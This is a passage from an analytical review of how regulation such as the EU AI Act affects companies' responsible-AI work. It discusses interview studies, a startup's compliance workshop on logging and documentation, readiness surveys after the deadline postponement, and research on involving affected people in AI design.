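Legal arguments are little help with problems the law does not cover. One product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that when fairness work addresses no near-term legal risk and would seriously hurt the product's results, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". They call what remains *minimum viable ethics*, a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

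Three participants said much of their teams' work had moved to legal compliance, which left too few resources for explainability (helping people understand why a system produced a result) and user agency (people's control over what a system does). One of them said the work now served the company's commercial and legal needs instead of the people who would use its products.

Three people out of 26 are too few to show how common this is. We also don't know what their teams would have done without the legal work. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, and several participants lost their jobs shortly before or after being interviewed. Having legal duties may have helped some teams survive.

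The effect of regulation also depends on whether compliance work adds to other work or replaces it. Suppose four people on a team of ten work on explainability. If a new law leads the company to hire six more people for compliance, explainability's share of the team falls from 40% to 25%, but the same four people still work on it. If the company hires nobody and the manager moves three of the four to compliance, most of the explainability work stops. The participants' complaints seem closer to the second case, in which users may lose protection that the company had been willing to provide.

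Non-legal arguments also supported only a narrow range of work. Staff who argued for ethics as a matter of product quality found it hard to justify work that affected only a small group of users. An engineer who wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement met resistance because that "little sliver of content" would not improve the product team's main numbers. Participants who understood these limits hoped that regulation and industry standards would help. They could therefore resent how compliance had narrowed their work and still want more regulation.

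A law can also widen safety work if it covers the neglected subject. Deng and colleagues cite interviews by Habiba and colleagues (2025) with German practitioners, who said that regulation, customers, corporate risk management and internal ethics policies shaped their formal explainability requirements. Privacy consistently ranked first in the four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, which the reviewers connect to existing privacy law. If frontier developers respond in the same way, laws about severe risks will shift their staff's attention towards those risks and away from everyday harms, although lawsuits over everyday harms may return some attention to them.

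### Preparing for rules that may change

Companies can respond to a law before it is passed. A participant from a large financial company told Wang and colleagues that the company already followed stricter rules than the law required, because the law might become stricter. Another, also from a large financial company, said that a company that goes beyond current law may build something that conflicts with a future law, which is a reason not to do more than the law requires. Only one participant described each incentive, so the study shows that both exist but not which is more common.

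Both reactions can make sense, even within one industry. If a safeguard costs $1 million to build now or $3 million to add in a hurry later, a company that sees a 50% chance that a future law will require it faces an expected cost of $1.5 million if it waits. Building now saves an expected $500,000. But if there is also a 30% chance that the law will instead require an incompatible design, and removing the old one would cost $2 million, the expected cost of building now rises to $1.6 million, which is $100,000 more than the expected cost of waiting. A clear early indication of which designs will be acceptable could change the company's decision to wait, while a stricter law might not.

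Some companies do more than the law requires in order to prevent a stricter law. A participant from an entertainment company said that if private companies don't act voluntarily, lawmakers are likely to impose requirements that are harder to meet. This voluntary safety work depends partly on regulation, so a researcher who counts only legally required changes would miss some of regulation's effect. Crediting the law with every improvement would overstate it.

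Legal pressure can also discourage responsible-AI work. Five of Wang and colleagues' 16 participants described cases where real or imagined legal constraints got in the way. For example, rules against collecting sensitive personal data can prevent a company from checking whether its system treats groups differently. One participant got around this by collecting people's pronouns instead of their gender. Another described uncertainty over whether responsible-AI work itself might create legal risk, and said companies worry that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing internal material. A company with that worry has a reason not to test, much like the company in Coglianese and Lazer's example that avoids a study because it might have to act on the result.

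The interviews for both *Minimum Viable Ethics* and the study by Wang and colleagues took place in 2023, before the AI Act entered into force. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues adds evidence from more industries and countries. They found that companies mostly improvised fairness tests and documentation before 2022, while studies since 2023 describe more dedicated roles and routine procedures. They also found many reports of companies writing policies, hiring staff and setting up internal governance because they expected regulation.

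That supports the idea that a law can have effects before anyone enforces it, but it doesn't show how large they are. Public interest in AI surged over the same years. Researchers also had more people with "responsible AI" in their job titles to interview, which could make practice look more professional than it was across the industry. The review's passage on regulation as an argument for investment cites 11 of the 161 studies, while more than 120 describe responsible-AI work losing out to other AI development.

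### What the reviewers recommend to lawmakers

Deng and colleagues first recommend requirements that match the stages and decisions of development work. Practitioners often find AI rules too abstract to use. If a rule requires only that a company "consider fairness", a product manager is left unsure when to do so and who decides. Tying an assessment to the choice of training data makes clear when it must happen and who is responsible. But frontier AI development methods change quickly, so a requirement that fits this year's process may not fit next year's.

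They next propose regulating a company's ability to do the work as well as the documents it produces. Laws could require or reward dedicated roles, continuing training, internal review and a clear route for raising concerns with senior managers. This would address the shortage of staff and expertise found throughout the studies. A regulator can check whether a company has filled a position, but the company can fill it without giving its holder any influence, as the applied scientist three months from launch discovered.

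The reviewers are particularly worried about symbolic compliance, and draw on research about older laws. Lauren Edelman showed how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating procedures that did not necessarily lead to reform. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in responses to privacy law. When a law is vague, companies work out for themselves what compliance looks like. Courts may then accept the resulting procedures as evidence that a company took care, even if its practices have not changed.

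To prevent this, Deng and colleagues suggest that companies should have to justify their trade-offs, explain why they chose particular safeguards and show how they acted on the risks they found. Showing how they acted would help most, because a regulator could compare a company's test results with later changes to the product. The other two requirements could produce the same paperwork the reviewers want to avoid, because a company can write a fluent justification for a decision it had already made.

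Finally, Deng and colleagues want regulators to make deliberate use of the effect that expected rules have on companies, and to design laws that can change with the technology, like the parts of the AI Act that the European Commission can update without a new law. These aims can conflict because some companies will wait for the next version if they believe a rule will keep changing, as Wang and colleagues' more cautious participant explained. If a deadline is postponed, companies may also conclude that preparing early was a waste of money, a risk the EU took when it delayed its high-risk duties. Deng and colleagues do not discuss such reactions in their recommendations, which no study in the review has tested as a package.

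### The missing frontier developers

Most of the 161 studies concern predictive or other traditional machine-learning systems, and most took place in Western countries. Deng and colleagues report that about 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, though they later give 38% for what appears to be the same measure. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The reviewers say it is unclear whether findings about documentation, accountability and expertise apply to the development of large generative models, and they call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

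Some of the findings probably do apply to those companies, which also have release dates. The loss of authority that Frimpong described from public documents resembles what ethics workers told Ali and colleagues. But the legal argument may work differently. Most of the staff in the interview studies advised product teams from outside, whereas safety researchers at a frontier developer may build some of the model's safeguards themselves. That could give them more influence over the product and less need for a lawyer's support. A fine that worries a bank may also matter little to a developer racing to release the most capable model.

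Few academic papers on AI safety study what happens inside AI companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that almost 94% relied on automated metrics. About 1% studied people, and 0.4% (about nine papers) audited a system. These figures include research on users as well as developers, so the share that studies AI companies from the inside must be even smaller.

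*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide to use a new model internally than about how they decide to release one. It cites researchers who suspect that formal governance of these decisions may be largely absent. A law could improve the report that accompanies a public release while engineers inside the company were already using the same model with few checks.

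A large part of the problem is that researchers have trouble getting interviews. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who agree to talk may differ from those who don't, and it is hard to know which way this biases the findings. Former employees may be more critical, while the most secretive companies may not be represented at all.

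But researchers can interview people who work at frontier developers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on anonymous interviews with research scientists, including at least seven working at frontier companies and four who had left. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, but they also covered how companies decide what to deploy. Similar interviews before and after a new law, checked against testing schedules and staff numbers, would give much better evidence of what the law changed. So far, researchers have come closer to this at small companies. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed up three compliance actions at a startup over the eight weeks after a workshop.

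## A startup that worked through the EU AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* is a study of a startup by its AI governance officer, Simon Jarvers, and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos of the Technical University of Munich, who has no connection to the company. Jarvers's job gave him access that most researchers lack. The startup makes AI tools for training and supporting workers in industry, and about ten people worked there in development and related roles. None of its products was high-risk under the AI Act, so most of the duties it worked through did not legally bind it, but its managers wanted to be ready in case that changed.

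The startup already held a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has policies and procedures for AI in general, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log and what its users must know. Developers at a certified company may therefore know little about what the Act requires of the product they are building. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call this the "last mile" problem, after the final stretch of a delivery route, which is disproportionately expensive.

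### From legal text to project tickets

Jarvers worked from the Act itself because the European technical standards that should spell out its requirements were unfinished. He picked the articles that affect developers' work and consulted legal scholars where the wording was ambiguous. He left out duties that fall mainly on managers or outside assessors. That left 14 requirements under six headings: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring. The chief technology officer then checked that the requirements were relevant to the company's work.

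The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most time managers thought the company could spare. Jarvers held it during a two-day planning meeting the company had already scheduled. Eight people took part: three AI engineers, four full-stack developers (who work on both the visible part of a product and the servers behind it) and a product owner, who decides what the team builds next. After a presentation, they split into three groups, and each took two of the six headings. For each requirement, they wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed and what the team could do. The plan allowed 20 minutes for writing down what the team could do, or a little over four minutes per requirement.

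The groups then charted all their proposals by effort and impact, discussing each one until they agreed. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos turned the proposals into specific actions and agreed on a twelve-month schedule with the chief technology officer. They entered the actions as tickets in Jira, which the company uses to assign and track development tasks. This puts compliance work in the same queue as new features and bug fixes, so developers will see it, but a manager can also move it down the list.

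### Three requirements, eight weeks later

The study follows three actions through the eight weeks after the workshop, each showing a different way developers related to the requirements. In *convergence*, the law requires work that the developers also consider a priority. In *existing practice*, the company already does what the law requires. In *disconnection*, developers see a requirement as administrative work that does not benefit the product.

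| Requirement | Pattern | What the team did | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Convergence | Installed a monitoring tool | 32 hours | Engineers can trace what the AI did |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Existing practice | Checked the chatbot and recorded the findings | 2 hours | No change to the product |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Disconnection | Drew diagrams of the system | 8 hours | No change to the product |

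Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. The developers wanted such records anyway, because when a customer reported an error, they had only the customer's description, which was often incomplete. They were already planning to install Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a language model's inputs and outputs and the time and cost of each step.

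Two developers set up the tool in two working days. On the first day they had a problem running it on the company's own cloud infrastructure. The chief technology officer gave them one more day, because a longer delay might have made the company miss a critical customer deadline. If they hadn't finished in time, the tool would probably have had to wait until after the delivery, even though everyone wanted it. The logs fall short of Article 12's requirement that certain high-risk systems identify the people who verified a result. They identify only the customer organisation, and recording individuals could raise privacy problems.

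Article 50 requires that people be able to tell when they are interacting with AI. It was the only one of the three duties that would soon bind the startup, because it covers chatbots whether or not they are high-risk. The startup's chatbot already had a name that alludes to a well-known chatbot, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that AI makes mistakes. The team judged that this was enough, recorded that judgment in a file and made no changes to the product.

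For the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams with them at three levels of detail, from the system's links with users and other software down to the internal structure of its main components. The diagrams cover only part of what Article 11 requires. The developers considered the diagrams' value beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping them up to date. The Act also provides for a simplified template for small companies, but eighteen months or more after the Act became law, the European Commission had still not published it. A company that writes full documentation before the template appears may have to redo it in another format.

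The developers responded similarly to formal risk management. They already looked for risks when they debugged, tested and reviewed code, and they thought the auditable process in Article 9 would help auditors without informing their own work. On the chart, risk management fell in the high-effort, low-impact corner, the "Money Pit", along with technical documentation and data governance. Much of the trouble with data governance was that the team struggled to work out what it had to do, since it uses other companies' models and trains none of its own.

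Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that the participants were sorting requirements by who benefits. Work that helped users or developers scored high on impact, and work that helped auditors and regulators scored low. But seven developers and engineers and a product owner drew this chart, and a safety manager at one of the startup's customers might have placed risk management elsewhere on it.

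The Act seems to have caused little of this work. The developers already intended to install the logging tool, which took 32 of the 42 hours spent on the three actions. The Act may have led them to install it sooner or to set aside two days for it. The disclosure was already in place. Only the diagrams were clearly made because of the Act, and the developers saw almost no use for them. Logging belongs in the row of Coglianese and Lazer's table where a company would do the work without a law.

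### How logs feed repeated testing

Iterative evaluation depends on records like these. Suppose the startup's software leaves a safety step out of the instructions for a machine, and a customer complains. Without logs, an engineer has to guess what the worker typed and try to reproduce the fault. Logs let the engineer look up the request and see whether the step was missing from the material the software gave the model or whether the model left it out. Those two faults need different repairs. After the repair, the engineer can add the request to the tests the team runs before each release, to catch the fault if a later change brings it back.

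The startup planned most of this loop. The team intended to add customer data to its tests, set up a procedure for human evaluation of the AI's output, and use the logs to improve error handling. It also planned to use the logs for monitoring after release and to connect the monitoring data to its risk assessment. The formal risk process that developers disliked would then draw on real failures, which might make it more useful to them.

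After eight weeks the tool was running in the live product, and one engineer said it already helped with customers' errors: "Now we can trace exactly what happened." The startup's practice had changed, but the study doesn't report how many faults the team found or fixed, so we can't tell whether the product became safer. If the engineers open the logs only after a complaint, they will miss cases where a worker followed a wrong instruction and never reported it. To find those cases, they would need to set aside time regularly to check the logs.

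### What the developers thought afterwards

The participants still worried about time. In a survey straight after the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with improving product quality for limited time and resources. But several said they had changed their view of regulation. One now found it interesting to treat legal requirements as a basis for improving the product "instead of being annoyed by them", another saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and a third had not realised how much the team had in common with the law.

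There are reasons to discount the change of view, though. Jarvers designed and presented the workshop, so participants were telling a colleague what they thought of his work, on a form that asked for their names. The form also asked for an example of a legal requirement that matched an improvement in quality, but not for one that got in the way. Participants answered the same eight questions about their attitudes before and after the workshop, but the paper relies on their comments and does not compare the two sets of scores.

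Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that Jarvers had a professional stake in the success of governance work at the company. They took some precautions. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and kept her own notes, Papakyriakopoulos reviewed the project every week, and the company checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem than the bias. The study covers one startup, which already had certificates and willing managers, and nobody followed a similar startup whose governance officer simply handed out a list of tasks. One workshop can't test the paper's argument that developers will feel more committed to plans they drew up themselves, though that may well be true. Eight weeks is also too short to learn whether anyone updates the diagrams or whether the team drops the remaining tickets at the next product launch. Jarvers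 and Papakyriakopoulos warn that the new attitudes "may prove ephemeral", and they are still tracking the company.

### Documents for people outside the company

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos do not think the developers' complaints justify dropping the requirements they found pointless, because anyone who oversees a self-interested company from outside needs evidence. They suggest changing how companies present the duty to developers. A manager can ask developers to document a system so that they can understand and improve it, or so that outsiders can check their work. Both reasons may be true of the same document, but the participants engaged more seriously with the first.

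I think they are right to defend the documents, although better presentation will help only to a limited extent. If a worker is hurt after following an instruction that the software generated, an investigator has to know which components produced it, and the developers who could explain may have left. The diagrams then need to be accurate, even though they were of no use to the developers, and people who think a document is pointless are unlikely to maintain it. A regulator could reduce this problem by relying more on records the work itself produces, such as logs, test results and repair tickets, and by keeping separate written descriptions short.

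### Two other studies of preparation

Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, found a similar divide. Practitioners broadly accepted requirements that formalised what their teams already did and resisted those that added documentation or process. They turned the Act into a 12-item guideline for agile teams, which build software in short cycles of two or three weeks, and asked 11 practitioners to rate each item from 1 to 5. Regular human review of AI output got a median of 5 for both relevance and feasibility. Documenting work so that others can trace AI's influence on it got a median of only 3 for feasibility and drew the survey's only "strongly disagree".

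These practitioners came from organisations of very different sizes, so the pattern at the startup is probably not limited to small companies. Those in regulated industries did not say they would find the guideline easier to adopt. But all 11 were judging a proposed guideline, which is easier than working under one. Schrader and colleagues also cite an earlier study of three German organisations, in which staff bypassed AI policies to keep up their pace of work.

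Most of the 15 respondents to the readiness survey in *From Obligation to Specification* had made less progress than the startup. Only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. In separate interviews, industry practitioners said they often handled AI Act work as a best-effort activity, and one survey respondent said the main challenge was finding capacity for it under daily delivery pressure. Respondents in high-risk settings scored 40 out of 100 on the paper's readiness index, against 60 for the others, even though they face the heaviest requirements under the Act. The high-risk group had only about five people, so one or two different answers could have changed the result.

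### Did companies keep preparing after the postponement?

That survey closed on 11 March 2026, when the delay to the high-risk duties was still a proposal. If companies were preparing mainly because of the deadline, their work should have slowed once the EU postponed it. There seems to be no direct evidence yet on whether it slowed.

A developer of high-risk software that began a twelve-month programme like the startup's at the end of 2025 would have missed the original deadline of 2 August 2026 by several months, but would meet the new one, 2 December 2027, with about a year to spare. A developer that started as late as the end of November 2026 could still finish on time. A manager who needs engineers for a product launch therefore has a reasonable case for postponing the work.

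The startup is a poor test because its products were not high-risk, so the proposed delay did not lift any deadline it faced. According to PwC's *EU’s Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* (2026), the European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, the same month as the workshop. The study of the startup reports no loss of interest over the following weeks.

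The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison comes from employers, most of whom use AI in personnel work rather than develop it. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, surveys them across Europe every year. In its 2025 survey, 18% of respondents said their organisations were very prepared for the AI Act and 20% said they were not at all prepared. HR Brew's *World of HR* (2025) reports that the 20% figure was unchanged from 2024. Readiness was therefore low, and by that measure had not improved, when employers still expected the duties to apply within a year.

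Littler (2026) ran the next survey in August and September, just after the delay became law, and nearly 500 people answered. Irish Legal News' *Littler Survey shows European employers face uncertain outlook* reports that 93% had taken at least one step to prepare. No single step had been taken by more than half, and only a quarter had made someone in the organisation responsible for compliance. HRD's *European employers unprepared for pay transparency and AI reforms* reported much the same in 2025, when most employers had not yet taken core steps.

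The 93% doesn't show that employers kept preparing, because an employer that ran one training session in 2025 and stopped all preparation in July 2026 has still taken a step. The 2025 and 2026 figures also measure different things, since an employer can take a step and remain unprepared. Littler sells legal advice to employers, so it has some interest in finding them unprepared.

Advisers have urged companies to continue their compliance work. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) told employers and their software suppliers that the delay was more time to prepare, "not a reprieve". Sharma, who runs his own firm, argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that business customers will keep asking AI vendors for evidence of compliance whatever the legal date. This is an opinion, but a plausible one, because a startup that sells to large manufacturers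 may fear losing a customer more than being fined. However, a vendor can answer a questionnaire with a document, so pressure from customers may sustain paperwork more reliably than testing.

Extra time also helps only if companies know what to prepare for. In a statement to the German parliament in March, Kilian (2026) said European technology companies were considerably uncertain about how to implement the Act. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the postponement for high-risk systems and asked for a similar one for the transparency duties on generative AI. With new transparency duties about to take effect in August, Bitkom complained that the two-year transition had in effect given companies no time to prepare, because important guidance had only just appeared. Bitkom was lobbying for a delay, so its complaint deserves somewhat less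 weight, but the startup had the same trouble with its missing template. If guidance for high-risk systems also arrives at the last moment, companies that wait for it will gain little from the additional sixteen months.

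## Whether regulation brings affected people into AI design

All participants in the startup's workshop worked for the startup. The industrial workers who use its software did not help decide how it should comply with the AI Act, and the Act gave them no right to do so. Participatory design would have given them a say in those decisions, but other priorities can easily displace it, so a company under pressure to release quickly may use it only if a rule requires it.

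### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mentions participation several times, but mostly in passages that don't require companies to do anything. *Article 95* requires the European AI Office and the member states to help get voluntary codes of conduct written, and it lists participation in design as one example of what a code might contain. Companies can decline to sign any code, and participation doesn't have to be included in one.

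Two other articles do bind companies, but only their matching recitals mention involving outsiders. Recitals are passages in the Act's preamble that explain the lawmakers' reasons but create no duties. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out how developers of high-risk systems must manage risk, and its *Recital 65* page covers the same subject. The Commission's *Article 27* page, in the version before the Digital Omnibus, sets out who must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 96* covers that assessment.

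| Subject | What companies must do | What the Act only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management by developers of high-risk systems | Consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups (Article 9) | "when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders" (Recital 65) |
| Rights assessment by some organisations that use high-risk systems | Identify the groups likely to be affected and the risks to them (Article 27) | "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups (Recital 96) |
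| Design of AI systems in general | Nothing | Stakeholder participation, through voluntary codes (Article 95) |

A developer can meet Article 9's duty to consider vulnerable groups without speaking to anyone in them. The article also requires that the risk remaining after all safeguards be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the developer will make it first, and the people who bear the risk might disagree. An objection to the system's whole purpose is hard to address through this process, because the article covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

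Article 27 is narrower, applying only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of AI in banking and insurance. It doesn't cover a private manufacturer that uses AI to sort job applications. The organisations it covers must make the assessment before they first use a system, but by then another company has usually finished designing it. Even if they consulted everyone affected, they couldn't easily change what the system does, though they could add safeguards or decide not to use it.

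In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues compared the Act's 180 recitals with its articles. Jarvers and one of his co-authors, Papakyriakopoulos, also wrote the study of the startup. Twelve recitals proposed some contact between companies and the people who use an AI system or live with its effects. Eight proposed informing these people and five proposed consulting or involving them (one proposed both). Only informing became a duty in the articles. Employers, for example, will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

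The best-known scale of participation, which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, ranks eight kinds of citizen participation by how much power they give people. Informing people is third from the bottom, among the forms she called tokenism. That ranking may undervalue it, because workers who know that their employer assesses them with AI can complain or ask their union to object. But they need details to argue their case, and Ullstein and colleagues point out that researchers and civil society groups have no right to see the technical documentation that developers must prepare.

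European privacy law goes slightly further. Under the GDPR, a company that assesses the risks of processing personal data "shall seek the views" of the people concerned or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", so the company makes the first decision about whether to ask. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) finds similarly weak requirements across recent American and European rules and attributes them to the different aims of those who supported participation. Advocates of community control wanted people to be able to refuse a technology, while regulators who favoured risk management wanted companies to understand and reduce its risks and were content to leave the details to them. The resulting rules often encouraged participation only vaguely and set no procedure for it.

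The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of the US Congress reintroduced in June 2025, would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders when they assess an algorithm's impact, including through participatory design. Its supporters have been revising it since 2019.

### Whom companies consult, and why

Even without a direct order, a company might consult affected people to avoid breaking some other rule. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the goals official guidance sets for stakeholder involvement with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 governments, international bodies and other non-commercial organisations. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involvement as a way to shift some decision-making power to the people AI affects, and 22 as a way to anticipate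 risks.

They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking most questions about one system each person had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. The practitioners mostly consulted people to make a better product: 58% cited understanding stakeholders' needs as a reason, and 48% cited better usability. Only 11% wanted to give affected people some control over the system, and they ranked this low among their reasons.

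Legal requirements were a reason for involving people for 28% of respondents, who ranked them second in importance among the reasons they had chosen. This is the study's best evidence that law can bring people into the process, but those people seem to have been mainly ones who could vouch that the product was legal. One interviewee's company consulted specialists so that they could "give us their professional OK". Practitioners involved their companies' own lawyers more often than any other internal group. The legal team helped decide whom to involve, according to 35% of respondents, while only 14% said the same of whoever was responsible for ethics.

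People outside the company who neither bought nor used the product rarely took part:

| Group | Respondents who said their system affected the group | Respondents who involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

Kallina and colleagues tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. The test is weak for the public because only about five of the 130 people surveyed (4%) reported involving it, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The percentages alone suggest that most teams building systems that affected the public did not consult it. Even if every team that consulted the public was building such a system, about 86% of the teams building one did not consult the public. The equivalent figure for affected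 non-users is about 66%.

These numbers may overstate stakeholder involvement. The researchers advertised the study as being about that topic, which probably attracted people who care about it. They recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform that could not select AI practitioners directly, so they relied on screening questions. Most participants were men in Britain. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the legal requirements respondents had in mind came mostly from other laws or from laws they expected.

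### Why prototype testing cannot change a system's purpose

Companies in the survey usually involved outsiders late in development, most commonly through prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees also said most outside involvement came in the later stages. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its intended users or other affected people. Nearly all said that managers, either their own or a customer's, set the objectives.

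An American healthcare model that Kroll and colleagues discuss shows what such late involvement can miss. The model selected patients with serious health needs for extra care, and its developers measured how ill each patient was by the cost of their past treatment. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their measure hid it.

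If the developers had shown a prototype to doctors and patients, the testers could have told them that the score was hard to read or needed an explanation, and the developers could have fixed either problem within days. But if a patient had objected that low spending doesn't mean good health, fixing that would have required a different model. The developers would have had to find data on illness, retrain the model, repeat the tests and perhaps renegotiate with a customer who had already approved the plan. In the first week of the project, they could have dealt with the same objection by changing a line in that plan. Patients might not have spotted the problem then either, but if they had, the developers could still have acted on it.

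Late consultation also gives managers more to lose from an unwelcome answer, because they have already promised a product and a date. Of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed, eight saw potential conflicts between stakeholders' input and their company's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers responded only to the danger of bad press.

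Kallina and colleagues propose using the law to make companies consult affected communities earlier. A company would have to complete an impact assessment at the very start of a project and report how it had agreed on the system's objective with those communities. The survey suggests that companies take legal requirements seriously when they notice them. But a company could still choose its objective first, then hold a meeting and describe the result as an agreement. An assessment would be harder to fake if it had to include the participants' objections and what the company changed in response, and if the participants received a copy they could dispute.

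### A toolkit that goes further than the Act

Some researchers have tried to use the existing law to increase participation. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) describe the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit (HEAT), which they built with an industry partner to guide product managers through the Act's requirements. The toolkit has seven areas of work, called spaces, that a team returns to throughout development, rather than a checklist. The first covers the business, the team and its principles. The others cover risk, stakeholder engagement, user-centred design, data, the model, and evaluation and care after release.

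The toolkit's most demanding task is in the first space. Before a team defines its system's purpose, which the Act requires, it has to justify using AI at all. The team describes the problem and whether injustice contributes to it, explains what AI would add, and compares AI with the best existing methods, including those that need no technology. It also has to answer criticisms of similar systems and account for past incidents. The toolkit gives examples of companies that decided against AI, including one that chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The task reopens the decision to use AI, which Kallina and colleagues' interviewees said managers had already made.

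The stakeholder space then offers three levels of involvement. At the lowest level, a company consults people much as it would in ordinary user research. At the next, people influence the product. At the highest, they help shape its purpose and scope through a long-term partnership. Hollanek and colleagues tell companies to pay outside participants for their time. Teams also have to answer questions such as whether participants could disagree, or withdraw without harming themselves or their communities.

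Hollanek and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not require any of this, but they argue that protecting human dignity and other fundamental rights, which it does require, might mean giving affected people real influence. A company's lawyer could reasonably reply that the lawmakers considered participation and put it in a voluntary article. In practice, the toolkit helps by placing the extra tasks beside the compulsory ones, so a product manager who opens it to prepare for an audit will at least come across the question of whom to consult. This matters because product managers often control the schedule.

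The people filling in HEAT don't always control the product's purpose. If senior managers have already sold the product to a customer, the person filling in the first space may have no power to act on the answer. A team short of time can also skip the stakeholder tasks and still comply with the Act. Hollanek and colleagues cite studies showing that practitioners seldom use AI ethics toolkits, which is why they designed HEAT with product managers and engineers. Their 2025 paper leaves user tests to later publications, so it offers no evidence that HEAT has changed or stopped a product.

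### When participants can change the system

On Wikipedia, outsiders could do more than comment on ORES, a machine-learning service that scored edits to the encyclopedia, for example by how likely they were to be vandalism. According to Kroll and colleagues, community members could raise problems, examine trial versions of the models, adjust their settings and correct the examples the models learned from. This resolved many biases and errors.

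Adjusting the model's sensitivity can change who is harmed by its mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are vandalism. On a sensitive setting, the model flags 140 edits, catching 45 of the 50 but also flagging 95 honest ones. On a stricter setting, it flags 50 edits, 35 of them vandalism and 15 honest. An engineer can calculate these results, but choosing between them requires judging whether it is worse to miss some vandalism or to discourage honest contributors. ORES let the Wikipedia community make that choice. Correcting the training examples gave the community even more influence, because it changed what the model learned to treat as damage.

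Many companies offer something much weaker, which some design researchers call "pseudo-participation". Users feel heard and designers feel they have listened, but the product doesn't change. A company can still produce an impressive record of such consultation, with dates, photographs and a summary of views. The consultation is symbolic compliance if the company does it to satisfy a rule, and it can do harm if it persuades a regulator that the affected people approved.

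Kroll and colleagues stress that participation worked for ORES only because everything around the system supported it. One of them, R. Stuart Geiger, also co-wrote the ORES study they rely on. Wikipedia's editors were already organised and used to making rules together, and they weren't racing a competitor to launch. Rejected job applicants, by contrast, have never met one another and don't know which model rejected them. Even on Wikipedia, experienced editors are probably more likely to take part than a newcomer who gives up after a model flags their first edit. No regulation prompted any of this, so ORES is evidence that participation can improve a system, but not that a law can bring participation about.

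### Is participation too slow and unrepresentative?

Developers have reasonable objections to involving outsiders. It costs money and delays the work, the participants may disagree, and a few dozen people cannot speak for the millions a product affects. Ullstein and colleagues describe a project in which researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity that distributes donated food, to develop a system for matching donations with recipients. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff reviewed the system's explanations in sessions that took only an hour each, but the project used a lot of resources because the researchers involved people repeatedly.

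Consulting affected people at the start can save a company time overall. If consultation takes three weeks and rebuilding a product around a different purpose takes twenty, consultation saves time on average when it has more than a 15% chance of preventing a rebuild. But this gives a company a reason to consult only if the fault would have forced it to rebuild. A bank whose customers reject a chatbot will have to fix it. An employer's hiring tool, however, can turn down good applicants for years without losing its developer a sale, because the applicants never find out why they failed. Developers are least likely to consult voluntarily in cases like the hiring tool, so a legal duty could add the most there.

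How much it matters that a group is unrepresentative depends on the group's purpose. To discover a problem, a company needs only one person who has experienced it and says so. If a fault affects 5% of people, a random group of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and a company that invites the people most at risk can use a smaller group. Participants can also supply knowledge that a development team lacks. In a machine-translation project that Ullstein and colleagues describe, more than 400 people without formal training, from at least 20 countries, helped produce data and tests for over 30 African languages.

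Representation matters much more when participants choose between people's interests, for example when they decide how many honest applicants a fraud detector may wrongly accuse. Sixty people have no authority to settle that for everyone else, and a company could pick sixty who are likely to agree with it. But usually a handful of managers and engineers decide instead, and they are even less representative. A sensible rule would let a small group raise objections that the company must answer, and leave the most serious choices to elected lawmakers or a regulator. Kaminski and Malgieri want to add a right for affected groups to challenge a system once it is in use, strong enough to change its design. People who were overlooked when participants were chosen could also use this right.

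### Public input at frontier developers

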